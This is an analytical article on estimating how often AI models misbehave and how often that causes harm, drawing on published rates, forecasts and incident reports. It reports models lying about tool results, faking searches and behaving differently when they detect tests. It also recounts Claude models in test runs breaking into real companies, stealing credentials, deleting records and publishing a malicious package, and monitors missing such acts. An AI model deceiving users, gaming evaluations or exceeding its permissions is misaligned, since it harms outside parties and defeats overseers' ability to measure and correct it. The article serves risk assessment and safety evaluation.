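The right-hand side is the odds of misbehavior, which nearly equal P(M) when misbehavior is rare. If a model misbehaves on 1 task in 10,000, tasks without misbehavior cause most of the harm when their chance of causing harm is more than about one ten-thousandth of the chance for tasks with misbehavior. The better a model follows its requirements, the more likely it is that most of the remaining harm comes from the second term.

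The second term also tends to dominate when many users are malicious, or when the safeguards work only against the model's mistakes. Asking for confirmation before each deletion would stop many unrequested deletions, but the departing employee would confirm each one. OpenAI acknowledges that model behavior alone can't deal with every risk, and also relies on usage policies and monitoring.

Changing the definition of misbehavior moves harm from one term to the other. If the company dropped its rule about managers' approval and the agent kept acting as before, P(M) would fall but the customers' data would be no safer. A low misbehavior rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list of requirements it was measured against. An assessor who reports only the first term should at least explain why the second is small.

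### When the harm is immediate

A draft standard that European standards bodies are preparing to support the AI Act defines harm in a way that sometimes leaves nothing to estimate in the second stage. *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), also known as prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for March 2027. It uses the familiar definition of risk and adds a note that the probability of harm includes exposure to a hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. These two factors are close to P1 and P2, although the note contains no instruction for providers to estimate them separately.

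Like the medical standard, the draft counts injury and damage to health as harm, but it also counts interference with fundamental rights, even without further damage. For example, looking at someone's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy even if they never find out. Once the interference has occurred, P2 for that harm is 1. A covert surveillance system can interfere with privacy while working exactly as intended, so there may be no misbehavior. The split is still useful for later harms, such as identity theft by someone who misuses the information.

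prEN 18228 treats property more narrowly than ISO 14971 does. It counts damage to property as harm only when the damage can lead to injury, damage to health or interference with rights. A hospital that lost its patients' allergy records would clearly meet that condition, while a shop that lost its stock list probably would not. In the database agent's case, lasting loss of customer data is harm under ISO 14971, but a provider following prEN 18228 would also have to consider how the loss could affect the customers.

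## Estimating how often a model misbehaves

If the first stage ends at the model's output, the assessor needs P(M), the share of tasks in which the model misbehaves. Engineers found that no feasible test could establish a similar figure for flight-control software, because the target failure rate was so low. Many language model failures are far more common, and OpenAI has begun to publish rates for some of them.

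In an argument made in 2023 and posted as a preprint in 2026, Khlaaf objects to treating AI failures as having a measurable rate. Khlaaf argues that because software failures are systematic, measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help find the design mistakes that caused them. Khlaaf thinks failures of machine learning models are even harder to measure, because the models are very large and nondeterministic.

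The infeasibility claim is too strong for language models. In the formula p = Σ Q(x) F(x), the chance of failure on a given input, F(x), is always 0 or 1 for an ordinary program. A model that chooses its words partly by chance can have any F(x) in between. A tester can estimate F(x) by sending the same request many times, so the randomness that Khlaaf counts against measurement doesn't prevent it. Popular models also handle so many requests that even unusual failures recur. Khlaaf's own example of a risk assessment puts the likelihood of a language model producing biased text between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

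Khlaaf's point about design mistakes is stronger, because a rate does not show why a model misbehaves or how the rate will change after retraining.

### Tests that find faults and tests that measure rates

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the older theory of software reliability to language models and argues that a model has no single reliability, because its failure rate depends on who uses it and for what. In one study Zhao cites, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. It would fail about 13% of the time for a user who drew 90% of their questions from the easier test and the rest from the harder one, and about 41% of the time for a user with the opposite mix.

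Zhao also separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to measure a failure rate, comparing the first to driving lessons and the second to a driving exam. An instructor makes the learner repeat the maneuvers that go badly, while an examiner tests something closer to ordinary driving. Counting the learner's mistakes during lessons would therefore give a poor estimate of how often they make them on the road.

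Most published safety tests of language models use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates can be a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of difficult prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in only 39 per 100,000 replies in real use. Its failure rate on difficult prompts about extremism and nonviolent crime was 0.0%, yet real use contained 4.6 and 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies, respectively. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use.

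Zhao lists ten choices an assessor must make before test results can support a claim about future use. The table applies them to the agent that works on a company's live customer database.

| Choice | Question for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which probability matters, and how low must it be? |
| Unit | Is it per command, per task or per hour? |
| Failure and severity | Does overwriting one record count the same as wiping a table? |
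| Judge | Who decides from the log whether anyone asked for the deletion? |
| Outcome model | Does a task just pass or fail, or can one task contain several failures? |
| Dependence | Do the test tasks share a customer, a codebase or an earlier conversation? |
| Operational profile | How often do real tasks involve live data or mismatched credentials? |
| Local robustness | Does the agent act differently if the user words the same request differently? |
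| Uncertainty | How far could the true rate be from the measured one? |
| Lifetime | Which changes to the model, its instructions or its tools make the result out of date? |

Some of these choices can greatly change the result. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's layout, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of one Llama model by up to 76 percentage points. Dependence between tests matters because related tests repeat much of the same information. If 200 users each have ten test conversations, and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is 0.1, the 2,000 conversations provide only about as much information as 1,050 independent ones.

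In a made-up example from Zhao, a company will accept a customer support model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model yet. About 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would produce these figures. The true rate may well be under the limit, and testing more conversations could show that.

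Zhao has not tried the whole procedure on a real service, and notes that extending it to agents needs further work because an agent's earlier actions change the conditions it faces later. The ten choices are still a useful check on published rates, few of which report all ten.

### One misbehavior in a million tasks

If the database agent carries out 100 million tasks a day and misbehaves in 1 task in a million, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. By the bound for failure-free tests, the developer would need about 3 million independent test tasks with no misbehavior to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence before release. A test of 1 million tasks would have a 37% chance of including no misbehavior.

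Customers would get through 3 million tasks in 43 minutes. Real use can therefore show very quickly how often the model misbehaves if someone checks the tasks, but by then the misbehavior has already reached customers.

### Extrapolating to rarer behavior

Researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues have tried to estimate rare behavior from much smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a harmless answer does not show that a request is harmless. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. They call the chance of compliance the request's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

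1. Draw a sample of requests, usually between 100 and 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate p for the worst request in a much larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions approaches one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship in step 3 is approximately a straight line.

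In practice, −log p shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3.

| Most dangerous requests | −log p | Elicitation probability | Source |
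|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests might produce no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a few requests in a larger set will produce one fairly often. The forecast is also sensitive to errors. If the second figure in the table were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the last forecast would fall from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 177.

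To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request's elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its misses must have been very large to produce that average error. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

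Someone guarding against misuse cares most about the worst request, but P(M) is closer to what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n requests produces the behavior when the model answers each once. They used 1,000 requests to forecast this chance for sets of up to 500,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error that large would move a risk by at least one level on the five-level medical grid. The forecasts are still more useful than a test of 1,000 requests that finds no misbehavior, which gives no estimate for events much rarer than 1 in 1,000.

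These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, because sampling thousands of full answers to each request takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used full answers and checked them for a keyword. Those estimates were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the experiment involved higher probabilities and just one model. In all the experiments, the test requests and the later requests came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behavior, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

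Later work has improved parts of the method. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with a more efficient way of sampling real harmful answers. They steer the model toward harmful answers, then correct for the steering. An answer that steering makes 10,000 times as likely counts one ten-thousandth as much. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to train agents whose worst behavior is easier to forecast. Neither paper tests the original forecasts against real use, and no other published work seems to.

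*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a different method for estimating how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the assumed mix of prompts, which supports Zhao's argument that a rate is specific to a pattern of use.

### Predictions before release and rates afterwards

The best way to check a predicted rate of misbehavior is to release the model and measure the actual rate. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this for four releases of the GPT-5 series, using about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Before each release, they took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model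 then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The third column shows what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

| Misbehavior | Predicted by simulation | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
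|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about the results of tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Pretending to search while using the browser as a calculator | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Most predictions were reasonably close. The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds where a comparison was possible, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's difficult prompts.

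Across all 20 kinds, however, Williams and colleagues could not show that the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20. Many rates had barely changed, so the old rates were already close. The simulation is more useful when behavior changes, but a developer does not know in advance when that will happen.

All five predictions that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. The largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and have since fixed the difference they consider the main cause. They calculate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

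The timing of the predictions is also a reason for some caution. The team registered its first predictions before GPT-5.4's release. It revised its method after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. None of the three versions clearly beat the old rates.

Outsiders can make similar but rougher predictions from public data. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's private data. OpenAI reports that the public data worked worst for technical misbehavior and for agents, where use has changed most since those conversations were collected.

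The comparison of predicted and actual rates covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it provides little evidence about an agent with access to a database. For agents, OpenAI has published simulations but not the corresponding rates after release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI issued with that model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Because an unreleased model could damage live systems, another model imitated the tools' responses.

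A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks, about 1 in 1,600, for severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking the user. It flagged 73 tasks, about 1 in 740, for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are correct and the tasks are independent, the 95% range for Astra's rate is about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 1,100. But the simulation covered only the model's final turn in each task. Earlier turns give the model more chances to misbehave, so the rate for whole tasks could be higher.

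### What distorts the estimate

Tests can mislead if the model recognizes them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a major advantage of the method. The advantage is smaller for agents. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

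If a model recognizes a share s of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate of misbehavior is 1 − s times the true rate. A share of 9.6% would hide about a tenth of the misbehavior, 50% would hide half, and 99% would make the measured rate 100 times lower than the true rate. The actual share may be higher than the model's written reasoning indicates, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

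OpenAI checked one version of this concern by removing every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way.

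Tests can also overestimate how often a model misbehaves, because a model may behave worse when it believes nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tested Astra, points to earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their instructions. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behavior before release remains difficult.

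A small change in the test can affect the measured rate as much as the model's suspicions do. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. To estimate the rate in real use, an assessor has to know how often real instructions omit such restrictions.

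Deliberate attacks are a separate problem because, as with medical devices, ordinary use is a poor guide to them. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a model's refusals each time, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also study the refusals, change the request, and share a version that works.

New versions make old measurements less relevant. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.2 begin only 29 days after its data for GPT-5.1. A developer can use the previous version's rate as a first guess, but the rate of lies about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rates for many kinds of misbehavior also varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model may explain part of this weekly variation.

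Finally, someone or something has to decide which outputs count as misbehavior. With millions of outputs, that is usually another model, and its mistakes matter most when misbehavior is rare. If the judge catches a share c of true cases and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable ones, the share of tasks it flags is:

P(M) × c + (1 − P(M)) × f

Suppose the database agent misbehaves in 1 task in a million, and the judge catches every case but wrongly flags 1 acceptable task in 10,000. In a million tasks, the judge will raise about 101 flags, of which about 100 will be false. People can review that many. If the judge instead misses half the misbehavior, people would have to review a huge number of unflagged tasks to find the missed cases, so the estimate may be half the true rate without anyone noticing.

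Such mistakes occur even in published tests. GPT-5.5's safety score on difficult prompts about hate was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, although its policies allow such translations.

### Rates, bounds and cases with neither

An assessor can measure misbehavior that is common in ordinary use and visible in the record, such as lies about tools and unrequested deletions by coding agents. The estimate might be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that is accurate enough for most risk decisions. The assessor should lean toward a higher estimate because the largest errors in OpenAI's predictions were all underestimates.

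If a realistic test finds no cases of misbehavior, it gives an upper bound on the rate. OpenAI's monitor flagged none of Astra's 54,218 tasks at a higher severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With 95% confidence, the rate of such actions in tasks like these is below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have caught every case and the model behaved as it would in real use. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can suggest how far below the bound the true rate lies, but they are too uncertain to replace it.

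Researchers can put an upper limit on the rate of even those kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. On their assumptions, they would probably have found any new kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The main assumption is that their search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is one earlier case, in which the same kind of search would have caught the calculator trick before GPT-5.1's release.

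Testing can't estimate or usefully bound the rate of some kinds of misbehavior. These include misbehavior that depends on a determined attacker, on tools or situations that don't exist yet, or on agents copying one another's misbehavior, since those agents' tasks are not independent tests. They also include deliberate deception that a judge can't recognize. If a model behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test, it could pass 3 million tests and the developer still wouldn't know how often it misbehaves in real use.

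## Estimating how often misbehavior causes harm

Suppose a database agent makes an unrequested deletion in 1 task in 10,000. To estimate how often customers lose data, the assessor also needs P2, the share of those deletions that cause lasting data loss. P2 depends mostly on the systems around the model.

### What P2 depends on

Whether a deletion ends in lasting loss depends on what the agent can reach, whether anyone notices in time, and whether the company can undo the damage:

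P2 = P(command reaches live data) × P(nobody stops it) × P(backups fail)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The table gives invented figures for two companies that use the same model.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested deletions that reach live data | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Of those, nobody stops the deletion in time | 1 in 10 | All |
| Of those, backups do not restore everything | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
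| P2 for lasting loss | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4 |

If the model misbehaves equally often at both, company A loses data once in 20 million tasks and company B once in 40,000. The companies chose the permissions, waiting periods and backups, so the developer could not have calculated either P2 from its own tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, likewise describes the outcomes of AI risks as highly dependent on human behavior and deployment conditions.

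P2 for injury also depends on who is exposed, so it would be higher at a hospital than at a shop with identical backups.

A developer that wants a single P2 for all its customers has to weight each customer's P2 by that customer's share of the misbehavior. If 99% of unrequested deletions happen at companies like A and 1% at companies like B, the average P2 is about 0.3%. Companies like B still suffer 83% of the losses, so a developer that surveyed only its careful customers would miss most of the harm.

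A deploying company can measure parts of its own P2 without waiting for an agent to misbehave, by deleting data from a copy of its system and checking how much it can recover. If 300 realistic practice deletions all end in full recovery, the company can be 95% confident that its backups fail less than 1% of the time. The practice deletions have to resemble what an agent would do. The PocketOS agent deleted the latest backups along with the live data, and a drill that removed a single table would not have revealed that weakness.

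### Incidents without a denominator

Real incidents are the most direct evidence of what happens after a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look, but the test environment was misconfigured and did have internet access.

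| Model | Runs | What it did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
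| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, until the model realized the system was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorized access |

The cases illustrate each part of P2. The open connection determined what the models could reach. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. The two organizations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the break-ins. A company can restore deleted records from a backup but can't undo the copying of private data. The security company was exposed only because it routinely installs new packages to scan them, and Mythos 5 had no information that the company existed.

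A probability calculated from these cases depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. That search missed some runs with internet access, so the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The scan found the seven known runs and nothing else of similar severity, which would make the rate about 1 in 69 million.

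Estimating P2 requires dividing by the number of runs in which a model misbehaved by attacking something outside the exercise, whether or not it got in. Both figures instead divide by the total number of runs, so neither is P2. All seven runs are on the list because the model did get in, so within the list P2 for unauthorized access is 100%. If attacks had failed in 93 other runs, P2 would be 7%. The seven runs are also not independent, since four of them repeated the same test and hit the same company.

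It can also be unclear which events to count as misbehavior in the denominator. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. The damage was the same under both readings, but an assessor who counted only the models' own errors as misbehavior might have excluded these cases in July and included them in September.

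P2 may be much lower in ordinary use than in these tests, which ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three main incidents, and that the filters on autonomous actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor's success rate on other misbehavior would therefore have been a poor estimate of its chance of catching this incident.

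Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there.

Public incident databases have the same gap on a larger scale. They list deletions that became news, and nobody knows how many others were restored from backups without making the news. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also said that companies report selectively, damage estimates vary widely between sources, and it is hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to an attack.

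Logging every detected misbehavior and what followed would solve much of this. If 2 of 400 logged deletions caused lasting loss, P2 would be 0.5%, with a 95% range from about 0.06% to 1.8%. But well-behaved models produce few cases to log. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 severe actions in its coding simulation. Even if all 34 had happened in real use and proved harmless, an assessor could say with 95% confidence only that P2 was below about 8%.

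### Expert estimates in a causal chain

When incidents are too few to count, an assessor can ask experts about the steps between a model and the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this for people who misuse AI. The authors work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

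1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cybercrime, their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only the most relevant.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, that say something about each number.
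5. Ask experts what each number would be if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total yearly damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The table shows the estimates for attacks without AI. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

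| Factor | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running their own code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
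| Keeping a connection to the network | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the nine percentages gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times. At $815,000 per success, the damage would be about $104 million a year. The ransom figure already accounts for the 70% of victims who don't pay.

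That total is only a rough guide, because multiplying most likely values does not give the average. The most likely number of groups is 10, but the range runs from 1 to 40, so the average is higher than 10. For quantities like this one, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the ends of the table's ranges are treated as absolute limits, this gives 13.5 groups. Applying the same formula to every row raises the total to about $162 million. The actual method is to fit a distribution to each estimate, draw thousands of random sets of values and calculate the total for each set.

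Some of the inputs are themselves based on several guesses. To estimate the number of groups at 10, the researchers started with about 700 criminals or gangs that rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of these groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the groups left both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups still left got in by exploiting a software weakness. Published figures related to the second 40% ran as high as 96%, partly because the sources measured different things. Using 96% would more than double both the number of groups and the estimated damage.

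Nine cybersecurity experts used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario. They gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. This process takes experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so the researchers had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. The AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

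In the other two, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages even where their best guesses had barely changed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

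In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

This chain doesn't produce a P2 for AI misbehavior, because it starts with the number of attackers rather than with something a model did. An assessor could get closer by dividing the number of extra successful attacks that AI makes possible by the number of times a model wrongly helped an attacker. But the method doesn't estimate that second number, and some of the extra attacks would come from help that wasn't misbehavior. The chain is more useful for showing the steps between a model's answer and a victim's loss. An attacker who gets perfect break-in code from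 a model still has eight more steps to complete, though the model may help with several of those too.

### Risk bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), requires less precision. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using this framework systematically examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They record the results and the assumptions behind them in a report card.

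Murray and colleagues quote the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The last factor is close to P2, and the other two make up the first stage. Once tests have shown that a model has the capability, the first factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the two stages.

Assessors choose probability bands that span orders of magnitude, then combine likelihood with severity in a matrix with ten risk levels. Severity ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic. Bands suit this kind of evidence well, since a dispute over whether P2 is 2% or 4% will often not change the result. But a company that halved its P2 by adding better backups might stay in the same band, which would hide the improvement.

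The framework's main advantage over choosing a few scenarios is that it covers possibilities systematically, so it may turn up a path to harm that nobody had thought of. Murray and colleagues warn that it can also produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Neither method provides evidence about P2, so an assessor who doesn't know how often backups fail still has to guess, although a wide band makes the guess look less precise.

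### Whether more steps help

Both methods depend on a problem being easier to estimate in parts, which is not always the case. The ransomware chain, for example, combines nine estimated probabilities. If their errors are independent and roughly follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the overall chance of success spans a factor of about 12. If all nine estimates are wrong in the same direction, the range spans a factor of nearly 400. An expert who could estimate the chance of success directly, with a range spanning a factor of 10, would do better than the chain in either case.

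Using fewer steps can also suit the available data better. The researchers found several sources on how many successful attacks criminals carry out, but almost none on failed attempts. So they estimated attempts partly by dividing successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, then multiplied attempts by a success rate again. For attacks without AI, estimating successes directly would have been simpler. The split becomes useful when AI changes only one factor, for example by letting a group attempt twice as many attacks without making each attack more likely to succeed.

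Some critics of the method would skip the chain, describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail, and ask how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. The experts can then allow for effects the chain leaves out, such as more criminals trying an attack that becomes very profitable, or companies spending more on defense as losses mount. The critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a chain designed by the researchers hides that disagreement.

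The method's developers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked a broad question may each picture a different attack. A chain also shows which step contributes most to the risk, so defenders know where to spend money. The developers' evidence that narrow questions work better comes from a textbook on expert judgment that cites studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996. Those studies are old and may not apply to this kind of problem. The developers also concede that combining the answers might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They have not compared the two approaches, though they would like to use direct estimates to check the chain.

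Murray and colleagues already acknowledged part of the objection in their paper. When experts judge whether a state's hackers could get into a network, they can draw on their experience of how such attempts usually end, but a list of specific ways in will always leave some out. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when data exist on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

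Until someone compares the two methods, it is sensible to get both a direct estimate of the total and one calculated from the chain. Experts should give their direct estimate before they see the chain, so that it does not influence them. If the two figures differ by a factor of 50, something is missing from the chain or from the experts' reasoning. For a database agent, the chain is short and the company can test most of its steps, so there is much less reason to rely on a direct guess.

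### What nobody has validated

Estimates of this kind have hardly been checked against real outcomes. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately changed. The expert objected to all three. However, they had warned the expert that some values might be false, and the changes were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points. Smaller errors also matter when many probabilities are multiplied together. If each of nine probabilities were 10% too high, their product would be about 2.4 times the correct value.

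Jackson and colleagues explain why a full check is difficult. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models try to anticipate have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, the data are poor, and attacks carried out without AI, which researchers need as a baseline, are becoming harder to find. Simulated experts give fairly consistent answers, but nobody has shown that their estimates are accurate in absolute terms. The workshop report is cautious about these methods even though several people who developed them, including Murray and Wisakanto, co-wrote it.

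The workshop participants suggested checking parts of a risk model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers can test the experts' estimate for one step by giving some novices access to an AI model and comparing their success at a task with that of novices without it. Outsiders could also check a prediction in the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues expect attacks per group to rise substantially once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. The absence of such a rise would count against the estimate, but a rise would not prove that AI caused it, because defenses and criminal markets change too.

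The participants were also skeptical of adding detail when data are scarce, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten parameters has 45, and most current models treat all parameters as independent. Many models also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so their totals are better read as lower bounds. Lower bounds may be enough for deciding which safeguard to add first, because two models can give different damage estimates and still rank the safeguards in the same order. A company that wants to show its risk is below a limit needs an upper bound, which these methods cannot yet provide.

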